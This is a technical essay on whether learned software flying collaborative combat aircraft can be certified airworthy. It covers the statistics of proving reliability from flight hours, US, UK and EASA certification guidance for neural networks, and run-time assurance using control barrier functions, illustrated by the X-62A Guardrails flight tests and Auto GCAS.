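The same target then takes 4.7 million hours in total. If engineers repair the fault, strictly the count starts again. They can't discard the failure and keep the earlier hours, because those hours were accumulated on the old software.

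The table assumes each wingman flies 200 hours a year. Its rows range from the 150 aircraft planned for this decade to 2,000, the upper end of the Air Force's estimate of its total purchase, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Looks To Have Analysis On Numbers, Unit Cost Goals For CCA*.

| Fleet | Hours a year | One per 100,000 hours, no failures | One per million hours, no failures | One per million hours, one failure |
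|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30,000 | 10 years | 100 years | 158 years |
| 500 | 100,000 | 3 years | 30 years | 47 years |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 1.5 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| 2,000 | 400,000 | 9 months | 7.5 years | 12 years |

A bigger fleet shortens the wait, but only by putting more aircraft into service before anyone has the evidence. Even a wingman that exactly met the target of one failure per million hours would have only a 5% chance of completing the three-million-hour test without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to fail only about once in 28 million hours.

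The autopilot in the prototype YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026 had made about 43 flights. Under the rule, its failure-free record just before the crash excluded only failure rates above roughly 7% per flight.

The calculation also depends on assuming a constant failure rate, which the Air Force tells its engineers to do only where it is warranted, giving bird strikes and lightning as examples. Software failures depend on the situation. A system may fly without fault for a thousand hours in a patrol pattern and fail the first time a fighter turns hard towards it during a rejoin. Hours spent far from other aircraft provide almost no evidence about collisions, so the team should count rejoins, in conditions like those the squadron will meet. Rejoins are rarer than flight hours, so the evidence is no easier to gather.

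### Evidence from outside the test flights

Software engineers have known about this limit for decades. Butler and Finelli of NASA discussed it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for civil aircraft, where the usual target for a catastrophic failure is one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. They found that models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate still needed far too much testing. Running several versions of a program, written by separate teams, helps only if the versions fail independently, and they argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

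In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using a Bayesian argument in which an assessor revises an initial belief about the system as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts with no particular view and sees the system run for n hours without a failure should give about even odds that it will run for another n. An assessor who is confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have been confident before the test, and the test will have added little.

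Later Bayesian work accepts this limit and asks how to use the prior belief honestly. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), start from the probability that the software has no relevant faults at all, and make the most pessimistic assumptions about the remaining possibilities. A simplified version shows how much that can help. Let p be the assessor's confidence, before flying, that the software is free of dangerous faults, and assume that if it isn't, its failure rate lies just above the target λ. The number of clean hours needed for 95% confidence is then:

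n = ln(19 × (1 − p) / p) / λ

With p at 50%, the assessor needs about 2.9 million hours for a target of one per million, so the prior belief barely reduces the requirement. With p at 90%, the requirement drops to about 750,000 hours, or 25 years for a fleet of 150. At 95%, no hours are needed, because the assessor is already as confident as the target requires.

The argument then depends on where the 90% came from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. It found that prior knowledge greatly reduces the testing needed if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing, but that some targets stay out of reach anyway. For a wingman, an engineer might reach 90% for a short, hand-written monitor whose every branch a colleague has checked. It is hard to see how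 anyone could justify that figure for a large neural network before it has flown. American military engineers will accept an airframe whose chance of catastrophic failure is one in ten million per flight, and they can defend that number because they understand how cracks grow and can take old aircraft apart to check. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a learned function fails.

MIL-STD-882E partly avoids the problem. For software, engineers first combine the severity of a mishap with the degree of control the software has, which determines how much analysis and testing the code must undergo. They do not estimate its probability of failure at this stage. The standard then offers example criteria for assigning a risk level, based on how many independent safeguards or human actions remain to prevent a mishap. If a software defect could lead to a catastrophe, the risk is high with none remaining,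 serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

On that scale, a rejoin is a serious risk if only the pilot's order to break off can stop a software error from causing a collision. Adding an automatic monitor would lower the risk to medium, provided nothing can defeat both the pilot and the monitor at once. The standard also ranks remedies, starting with removing the hazard by design, then design changes that reduce it, engineered safeguards, warnings, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, such as by only training pilots to watch the wingman.

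### Cheap aircraft and the people near them

If proof takes a century, one response is to stop requiring it, at least where the only thing at stake is an aircraft that the air force can accept losing. Such aircraft are called "attritable". *Attritable Aircraft* (Dean, 2021) explains that they should fly many missions, unlike disposable aircraft, and that losing one is acceptable if the operator gains more from the exchange than the enemy does.

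Recent losses have strengthened the argument. Air Force officials told lawmakers in May 2026 that about two dozen MQ-9A Reapers, which cost up to $50 million each, had gone down in the campaign against Iran (Thubron, *After losing about $1 billion in Reaper drones over Iran*). The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, now wants large numbers of cheaper aircraft and has called it unsustainable to depend on types that cost more than $30 million.

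Engineers can learn from losing an aircraft in testing. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that after the April crash, which injured nobody, General Atomics' president David Alexander said people learn more from setbacks than from successes. The Air Force stopped flying the type while it investigated but kept the rest of the programme going (Defense Daily, *YFQ-42A Dark Merlin Resumes Flight Tests for CCA Program*). Uncrewed aircraft also keep the aviator out of danger (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024, *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems*), which removes the main reason crewed test programmes move so carefully.

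The cost of crashes also supports this view. At one crash per 100,000 hours, a $30 million wingman costs $300 in expected losses for every hour it flies. At one per 10,000 hours, it costs $3,000 an hour, and a fleet of 150 would lose three jets a year, worth $90 million. A commander might well accept those losses rather than wait for a safer jet that arrives too late, and I think the commander would be right for an aircraft flying alone over an empty range.

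The argument for a looser target on cheaper aircraft weakens when people are nearby. A single death makes a mishap catastrophic whatever the aircraft cost, so the target for a collision with a crewed F-22 needs to be the same whether the wingman is worth $30 million or $300,000. The same applies on the ground, where airmen stand just as close to a cheap jet when they load missiles under its wing.

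Dean's reasoning about exchanges does not apply to accidents either. A wingman shot down while drawing fire away from a crewed fighter has achieved something, but one that flies into the ground on a training sortie does the enemy no harm, and its loss is useful only if engineers find out why it crashed.

The same software can cause both kinds of hazard, which makes the problem harder. Suppose an air force tolerates one crash per 10,000 hours for an uncrewed wingman, because nobody is on board, but no more than one collision with a crewed aircraft per million hours. Then at most one crash in a hundred may involve hitting a crewed aircraft. By the rule of three, showing this by counting would take about 300 crashes without a collision. Nobody will run that test, so the evidence must come from the design, for example from a separate safeguard that turns the wingman away from crewed aircraft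 however its other software fails. Until a programme has such evidence, it can still take risks with cheap aircraft, as long as it keeps them over empty ground and away from crewed jets.

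## Getting a learned function approved for flight

Flying hours alone cannot show that a learned function is safe, so the team has to argue from how engineers designed, trained and checked it. In the US Air Force, the team makes that argument in a fixed sequence of documents. Suppose a contractor wants a trained neural network to fly the rejoin on a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA).

### From plan to approval

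The programme office begins with an airworthiness plan, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Process Overview and Terminology* (2021). In the plan, the office and the Technical Airworthiness Authority agree which air system is under assessment and how the office will get approval and keep it throughout the aircraft's service life. U.S. Air Force instructions for these plans also require the office to explain how it will preserve its supporting data for later assessments. For a neural network, those data should arguably include the training sets, the simulator and every version of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Without them, nobody could later work out how the network came to behave as it does.

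The office and the authority then agree on the certification basis, which lists the criteria that apply to this design, the standard for meeting each one and the accepted method of proof. They normally start from MIL-HDBK-516, the Pentagon's handbook of airworthiness criteria, and tailor it to the aircraft.

Engineers gather evidence on whether the design meets each criterion, and experts whom the authority has endorsed for particular paragraphs of the handbook judge whether that evidence is good enough. The compliance report lists their findings and the risk from every criterion the design fails. Once the right official has accepted those risks, the authority issues a military type certificate or, for a design that falls too far short of its certification basis, a military flight release. The programme manager then issues a separate certificate for each jet that matches the approved configuration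 and is in a condition to fly safely.

For a learned function, tailoring the certification criteria may matter more than any later step. If the software criteria stay as they are and the rejoin network fails one, the compliance report records a shortfall, and an acquisition official has to sign for the risk of a collision. If the engineers replace that criterion with one the network can meet, the design complies and there is no shortfall to sign for. The replacement may be sensible, and even safer, but it moves the decision from a risk acceptance authority to the people who agree the certification basis, and a reviewer who reads only the list of shortfalls will miss it.

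### What changed in the handbook

The Air Force published revision D of the handbook on 29 May 2026, after three years of work with industry, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. Revision C dated from 2014. Each entry now consists of a standard and a method of compliance, and no longer opens with a separate criterion statement. The method separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those they can leave until operations or operational testing. Within each group, the handbook sorts the checks into examination, analysis, demonstration and test, and counts them.

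Dividing the proof by when it is needed should help a team whose neural network has flown only in simulation. The team can see which proof it needs before the first flight and which can wait for data from real rejoins.

Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), published a year before the handbook, forecast a larger shift, in which most criteria about how developers work would disappear and engineers would judge outcomes against measurable standards. It also predicted that existing contracts would stay on revision C and new ones would use revision D, with no mixing of the two, and that some sections would keep their old content until later updates. The Air Force awarded the CCA production contracts 19 days after revision D came out, but the aircraft's prototypes date from the time of revision C. Which revision applies could therefore affect how engineers judge the software.

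Shifting from process rules to outcomes would remove an obstacle for learned functions, whose developers could hardly meet rules meant for hand-written code. But software engineers rely on process because tests cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, and that limit applies to a network as much as to any other program.

### Why trained weights cannot be traced

The best-known set of process rules is DO-178C, the civil standard for aircraft software. It grades software by the effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety), and requires more evidence at each higher level. The standard is one acceptable way to satisfy American civil rules, but not the only one, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Britain's military regulator includes DO-178C among its assurance frameworks.

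Developers who follow DO-178C break each high-level requirement into detailed low-level ones, write code for those, and record the links in both directions. Except at the lowest assurance levels, a reviewer can then trace a piece of code back to its requirement. For example, Hobbs and colleagues wanted to limit the wingman's closing speed near the fighter to 10 feet per second. In hand-written code, some line compares the closing speed with 10, and a reviewer can find that line and delete it to see which test fails. A network has no such line, because if it has learned the rule, the rule exists only as the joint effect of thousands or millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself.

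Testers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a line that no test reaches may hide unintended behaviour. This measure doesn't work for a neural network, which performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) notes that a single random input can reach 100% coverage. The researchers also considered treating the weights as a settings file, which DO-178C allows. Developers would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is practical for a short table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

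Engineers train the network on powerful computers but run it on small ones built for aircraft. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, this difference in hardware can subtly change the network's output unless engineers strictly control that difference.

### What the military authorities ask for instead

The U.S. Air Force addressed the problem in a 2022 advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*. It calls learned functions "complex functions" and warns that they typically do not meet all the verification expectations in the handbook's section on software, because they can be non-deterministic and the usual tests and analyses may not be enough.

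The first reason is too broad. A network that no longer learns responds consistently to similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, so its output is not random. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from the weights how it will respond to an input unlike any in its training or tests.

In place of the usual proof, a U.S. Air Force advisory directs programme offices to bring their plans to the service's airworthiness engineers early. The offices may have to build a special architecture around the function and agree their own standards and methods of compliance. The advisory contains no sample criterion or performance threshold, and unlike an Air Force directive, it is meant only to raise awareness and is not mandatory. It applies to every version of the handbook, and Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* still listed it as current in February 2026.

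Britain's advice is more detailed. The Military Aviation Authority's regulatory notice RN/2025/04, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. For an aircraft that needs certification, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a record of how it proposes to assure the AI, and get the regulator's agreement to it as early as possible. Makers of uncrewed aircraft outside full certification should also talk to the regulator early.

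The authority recommends that early applications use a model that is fixed after training and operates within a defined operational design domain. It expects software that keeps adapting in flight to pose significant certification challenges. It also wants designers to lower the AI's criticality as far as practicable, for example by adding a conventional monitor. For the rejoin, the domain might allow one wingman and one fighter, in daylight, within stated speeds and turn rates. The network would have no authority to steer outside that domain.

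The Military Aviation Authority also holds in the notice that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible, and that testing is no substitute for development assurance, meaning disciplined control over how engineers specify, build and check the system. Applicants should acknowledge that the AI may behave abnormally and should limit the consequences. They must also include the AI's risks in the aircraft's safety case and state their uncertainty about any figures.

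Britain's position therefore leaves a gap, because testing cannot replace development assurance and no settled form of development assurance exists for a learned function. The authority concedes that it cannot yet prescribe a solution that does not rely on the system's architecture. In practice, both countries steer applicants towards designs that depend less on the network.

### A sign reader at Level D and Level C

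*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that finds and reads runway signs in images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft. The required rigour depends on how the system's output is used. If the system only shows the sign to a pilot who is looking out anyway, a mistake has minor effects, and the software is Level D. If it triggers a warning or brakes the aircraft before it crosses a holding point without clearance, the software is Level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, the software is Level B or A.

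For Level D, the 2022 analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues treats the finished network as the low-level design, which developers normally write out as low-level requirements. Engineers still write the high-level requirements in ordinary language. For the sign reader, the main objectives then work out like this:

| Objective at Level D | How the team meets it |
|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements that match the system's purpose | State which signs the system must read, from what distance and in what weather |
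| Show that they are accurate and consistent | Colleagues review the text |
| Test every requirement | Write test cases for each one and check that none is missing |
| Behave correctly with normal inputs | Run images from within the stated conditions |
| Cope with abnormal inputs | Run images from outside them |
| Work on the aircraft's computer | Run the tests on that computer |
| Write low-level requirements and trace them | Not required at Level D |

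The approach works because of the last row. The network is no easier to understand, but the gap in tracing lies between the high-level requirements and the weights. The standard does not require anyone to check that part of the chain at Level D, where a failure does little harm.

Level C added 23 objectives for the sign reader, and the team changed the design to meet them. Two networks of different types now read each image. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional monitor compares the results and blocks the output unless both networks detect the same sign in roughly the same place. Dmitriev and colleagues met 14 of the objectives directly and four by testing the network instead of the code on the aircraft. For the other five, which include tracing and test coverage, they argued that the two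 networks and the monitor make up for the missing evidence.

Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the two networks not making the same mistake. Both learned from simulated images of the same three airports, and thick fog hides a sign from both. Butler and Finelli's objection about proving independence applies here too. The monitor is also fairly tolerant. It divides the area that the two networks' boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts any score of 0.32 or more. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, score 0.33 and pass. The team chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, which measures usefulness.

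The dataset is also small. The team's table lists 552 tagged images, 48 of which show snow. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 552 independent images would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.5% per sign. At that rate, an aircraft that passes 20 signs on its way to the runway would misread at least one on about one trip in ten. That may be tolerable for a cockpit aid, and the work was a research case, not an application to a regulator.

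Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has taken a simpler function to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its network suggests efficient cruising altitudes to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs far more computing. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at Level D and sent the agency a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, which the agency recorded in an issue paper, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. The agency did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

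The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a network is part of a larger system. This does not rule out the Level C sign reader, in which each network meets only Level D, because the case for it rests on redundancy. But the regulator would have to accept that the networks are redundant.

The rejoin is much harder than either example. An undetected error in the fighter's position at 300 feet could cause a collision, so a network that nothing else checks would be Level A. Its designers would have to make something else responsible for preventing the collision before any of the methods in this example could apply.

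### Civil standards that are still drafts

To fill the gap, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for avionics, has been writing a process standard for civil aviation since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard adds a machine learning stage between designing the system and writing ordinary software. In that stage, engineers set requirements for both the data and the function, keep training data separate from test data, and verify the trained model. They then check that the model keeps its performance when moved to the aircraft's computer.

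The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, and only those that stay fixed after training. It may not be used for anything above Level C, and it leaves out information security and human factors. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a new target of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The committee's study of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

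The Federal Aviation Administration's more basic objection is that the draft puts too much weight on how developers produce a model and too little on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants applicants to define and prove properties of the finished network, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. The agency has a good case, because a team can document its training perfectly and still produce a network that fails on inputs nobody sampled. The case for examining the process comes from Britain's military regulator, which argues that tests of the finished product can never cover enough. A wingman needs both kinds of evidence, and an approval based on only one should carry tighter limits.

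EASA has moved further towards binding rules. It initially accepts only supervised learning done before the system enters service, and no learned components at Level A or B. In November 2025 it published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not yet published its responses or a second proposal applying the rules to particular parts of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA proposed the rules in response to the EU's AI Act, whose duties for AI safety components in products now start on 2 August 2028. The EU applies these duties to civil aviation mainly through aviation legislation, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

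In June 2026 the agency also released a third issue of its guidance paper for comment. The new issue covers reinforcement learning and what EASA (2026) calls advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that act under human oversight from those that act with limited or no human intervention in real time. A wingman could move from the first group to the second whenever its pilot gets busy.

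| Guidance | Status | Covers | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force advisory | Issued October 2022 | Learned functions in safety-critical roles | Criteria and thresholds, which each programme agrees |
| UK notice RN/2025/04 | In effect since October 2025 | AI that influences flight path, engines or safety features | Numerical targets |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, fixed models up to Level C | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning |
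| EASA's proposed rules | Comments closed, responses pending in September 2026 | AI that assists or cooperates with people | Rules for each part of aviation |
| EASA's guidance, third issue | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Final text |

The civil documents do not bind air forces. But Britain's military regulator refers applicants to EASA's guidance and to the SAE and EUROCAE work, so civil decisions will probably influence military ones.

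### Combat manoeuvring and the missing numbers

Civil methods suit functions that have a right answer. The Collins network replaces an algorithm, so engineers can compare the two at any point. A person can label each image of a sign with its correct reading. Combat manoeuvring has no such algorithm or labels to check against. Engineers often train software for it by reinforcement learning, as in the formation flight that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, where the nearest things to a requirement are the simulator and the scoring rule. The coming civil standard checks the quality of labelled examples, which this kind of training does not use.

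The number of possible situations also grows very quickly. Suppose eight quantities describe a rejoin: three for the wingman's position relative to the fighter, three for its relative velocity, and two for the fighter's speed and bank. Ten values of each give 100 million combinations. One minute of each adds up to 190 years of flying, which a thousand computers simulating in real time would finish in about ten weeks. Adding one hostile jet with eight quantities of its own would increase that to 19 million years. Even then the grid would be coarse, and an enemy pilot would look for situations it missed.

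The civil approach should transfer reasonably well to a rejoin with a cooperative fighter, as long as the network stays fixed and its operational design domain is narrow, but it transfers badly to a dogfight. That matters less than it may seem, because airworthiness only requires the wingman to stay under control, inside its airspace and clear of friendly aircraft. If a separate, conventional function ensures this, the network's tactics can remain largely unproven for safety purposes. If the network itself has to ensure it during a fight, no existing or planned civil document comes close to covering the case.

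The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude almost any large neural network. EASA accepts that full insight into a model may not be possible and expects extra safeguards to compensate. For a wingman, EASA's position is more practical, provided the safeguards do not depend on the network's explanations of its own behaviour.

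A fairer complaint is that neither the American advisory nor the British notice specifies how accurate a network must be, how many test cases are enough, or how far a monitor may lower the network's criticality. Two offices could bring similar networks to different engineers and get different answers, and a programme under schedule pressure has an incentive to look for the more lenient engineer. The defence is that nobody has the service record to justify a general figure, and that a number picked too early would become a target to satisfy on paper.

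The Military Aviation Authority offers one way to find a figure. Where AI replaces software or human decisions, applicants can start from the existing performance target and may be able to argue that the AI is, overall, at least equivalent. For a rejoin, the baseline could be the record of human wingmen, whose collisions and near misses air forces have investigated for decades. A programme would have to adjust that record for the conditions in which those pilots flew and for their ability to look out of the window, which the network may lack.

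## Limiting what a learned pilot can do in flight

Engineers who can't prove that a neural network will always fly safely can put a simpler program, whose code people can read and check, between the network and the flight controls. This design is called run-time assurance. The program passes the network's commands through while the aircraft is well inside its limits, and changes them or takes over before the aircraft exceeds one. The team then has to show that the program catches every dangerous mistake in time, rather than that the network never makes one.

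### The parts and the assurance each needs

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. A complex function, here the learned software that flies the rejoin, issues commands. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is heading for danger. If it is, a switch transfers control to a backup controller, a conventional program that does something simple, such as turning away and holding height. The monitor and the backup need position and speed data that engineers have good reason to trust.

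Each part can then have a different level of assurance. On the civil scale, a rejoin error that could cause a collision calls for Level A, and the levels divide like this:

| Part | Job in the rejoin | Level | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned function | Flies the approach | C or higher | Nobody has a settled way to reach Level C |
| Input data | Give the position, speed and time of both jets | A | The learned function often uses the same data |
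| Monitor | Compares the wingman's path with the minimum distance | A | It must recognise every dangerous situation |
| Switch | Selects the learned function or the backup | A | It must act in time |
| Backup controller | Turns away and holds height | A | It must be safe from wherever it takes over |

Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for accepting only Level C assurance for the learned function. The function must reach Level C, the monitor must detect all of the function's failures in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. Engineers can meet the third condition by isolating the monitor from the learned function. Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two.

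Designers may also claim this reduction only once. The sign reader reached Level C by combining two Level D networks with a monitor. If a wingman's designers used run-time assurance to lower the rejoin network from Level A to Level C, and then replaced it with two Level D networks, they would be taking credit for the architecture twice.

The difficulty of detecting every failure depends on what the monitor checks. If it checks the network's inputs, it has to recognise the ones the network handles badly, and many programs that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. Inputs that look familiar but still cause errors are harder to catch, because nobody knows in advance what they are. If the monitor checks only the outputs, someone has to define a safe command without knowing the situation that produced it. Monitoring the aircraft itself is easier. If a wingman is 400 ft from the fighter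 and closing too fast, the monitor can detect the danger without identifying its cause.

### A margin that may shrink only so fast

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a number, h, that measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If the limit is a minimum height, h is the aircraft's height above that minimum. For avoiding a collision, h can be the distance to the other jet minus the minimum allowed distance.

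A jet that starts to level off only when h reaches zero will go through the floor, so the rule limits how fast h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The engineers choose the constant k. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but its permitted rate of decrease nears zero as h does. An aircraft that obeys the rule can get arbitrarily close to the limit without crossing it.

Suppose a rule limits an aircraft's descent rate, in feet per second, to 0.2 times its height in feet above a floor. The aircraft may then descend at up to 400 ft per second when it is 2,000 ft above the floor, 100 ft per second at 500 ft, and 10 ft per second at 50 ft. If it always descends as fast as the rule allows, it takes about seven seconds to go from 2,000 ft to 500 ft and never reaches the floor.

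A safety filter applies the rule to the flight controller's commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter that chooses, from the commands that satisfy the rule, the one closest to the flight controller's command. At 1,000 ft, where the limit is 200 ft per second, a command to descend at 150 ft per second passes unchanged, and a command to descend at 300 is reduced to 200. The filter changes only commands that would break the rule, so a network could keep pursuing a target while the filter keeps the aircraft above the altitude floor.

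Height makes this sound easier than it is. Pulling the stick back changes the jet's pitch first and its height only afterwards, so the rate of change of h doesn't contain the pull at all, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. One remedy is to build a second margin out of the first:

h₂ = (rate of change of h) + k × h

The filter then applies the same kind of rule to h₂, which a pull does affect. Molnar and colleagues compared several such constructions in simulations where a jet had to both avoid another aircraft and stay inside a geofence (a boundary in the air). They found that a careless choice of construction leaves some controls unused. For example, the jet might avoid a collision without banking when a bank would have helped.

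### Why the g-limit matters

The proof behind this filter assumes that the aircraft can do whatever the rule requires. A real jet can pull only a limited number of g, the multiple of its weight that its wings must lift. Molnar and colleagues leave such limits to later work and warn that capping the command loses the formal guarantee. They tuned their simulated jet so that its commands stayed reasonable.

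For a jet diving at 35 degrees and 700 ft per second, the height lost in a wings-level pull-out at n times gravity is:

height lost = (speed² / gravity) × ln((n − cos 35°) / (n − 1))

The jet loses about 670 ft of altitude in a 5 g pull. It also loses 400 ft every second before the pull begins, so a one-second delay raises the total to about 1,100 ft and a two-second delay to about 1,500 ft. At 4 g, the pull alone takes nearly 900 ft.

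The table applies these numbers to the barrier rule. For each value of k, it gives the lowest height at which the rule would allow the dive, the pull the jet would need to keep obeying the rule from there, and the longest delay it could survive if it pulled 5 g.

| k per second | Lowest height allowed | Pull needed to obey the rule | Delay a 5 g pull-out survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000 ft | 3.9 g | 3.3 seconds |
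| 0.3 | 1,300 ft | 5.4 g | 1.7 seconds |
| 0.4 | 1,000 ft | 6.9 g | 0.8 seconds |
| 0.6 | 670 ft | 9.9 g | None |

With k at 0.6, the jet can obey the rule down to 670 ft and still go through the floor, because it can't pull up hard enough to stop in time. Engineers therefore have to choose k based on the available g and the longest delay in the system. But a low value reduces performance. At 0.2, the filter forbids this dive below 2,000 ft, even though a jet that reacted at once could recover from 700 ft.

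### The 2024 flight tests on the X-62A

One way around the problem is to measure the margin by predicting an escape. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) present Guardrails, a system that repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started immediately. The margin is the smallest gap to any limit along that predicted path, and it also takes into account whether the manoeuvre ends in a safe state. Because the backup manoeuvre commands only what the jet can do, the calculation already includes the g-limit.

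Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly from one controller to the other. It blends them:

command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup's command

The weight w on the backup's command is 1 when the margin is zero and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. If the pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.2 g, the backup commands 1.5 g and w is 0.75, the blended command is about 1.2 g. Blending needs much less computing than the usual filter, which must calculate how every part of the aircraft's state affects the predicted margin.

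The backup on the test aircraft was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. In a level turn, the g-load depends only on the bank angle. It is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75 degrees, just under the 4 g limit for the tests.

The team flew Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points in five flights. They tested g limits of 0.2 and 4 g, an altitude floor of 18,700 ft, a ceiling of 22,700 ft and a geofence, first separately and then in combination. The results came out in March 2026.

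A human pilot supplied the commands in every test, usually with instructions to break a limit. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, and the jet stayed between them. In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the boundary, then held it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary. In the longest test described, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits over ten minutes. The jet never crossed the floor, the ceiling or the geofence.

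The aircraft exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its command within the limits, but the aircraft overshot the command because it responded in a more complicated way than modeled. When the pilot kept trying to descend below the floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and Guardrails. Guardrails also intervened earlier than it needed to, well above the floor.

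In some of the tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which no limit covered. The model leaves out airspeed changes and wind, and treats the jet as a point that always flies where its nose points. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. The altitude floor was more than 16,000 ft above the desert, so a slow jet had plenty of height to recover, but one following terrain would not.

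Fourteen successes in 14 attempts are statistically consistent with a failure rate of almost 20%. The tests are stronger evidence than that figure suggests, because a pilot trying to break a limit reveals more than one flying normally. But the team had chosen and simulated the test points beforehand, and Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software.

The bigger reservation about using the method for a wingman is that no learned function flew the aircraft in the tests. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for AI as well as for people. In theory, the source of the commands hardly matters, because the proof only requires that they not jump as the aircraft's state changes. In practice, a network can reverse its commands far faster than a person moves a stick, which could worsen the bobbing. A network that trains with the filter running may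 also learn to rely on it and spend much of its time at the edge of what the filter allows. Only flights with a network in control can show whether these problems occur. The tests are good evidence that the method can keep a fast jet inside a box of air, but they didn't involve a second aircraft. Collision, the hazard that matters most in a rejoin, therefore remains untested, and Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work.

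### The system already on F-16s

For more than a decade, fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot when the jet is about to hit the ground. It compares the predicted flight path with a digital terrain map, using navigation data and a model of what the aircraft can do. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. Pilots can override it, and before the flight they choose how much clearance it should leave. It acts at the last instant to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying. Avoiding such interference also affects whether pilots trust the system enough to leave it on.

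The Air Force began putting the automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16s in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died flying into terrain in the last two months of that year, and the system saved two others within four months of its introduction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-35 received it in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes work to expand and upgrade the system on F-16s.

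In the best-known save, a student passed out under high g. As the jet fell towards the ground, the system rolled it upright and started to pull up, and the student woke up and pulled harder.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of aircraft and pilots saved by the system, at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the total at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, and Lockheed Martin's page seems old because it still describes the F-35 introduction as a plan, so the true figure may be higher.

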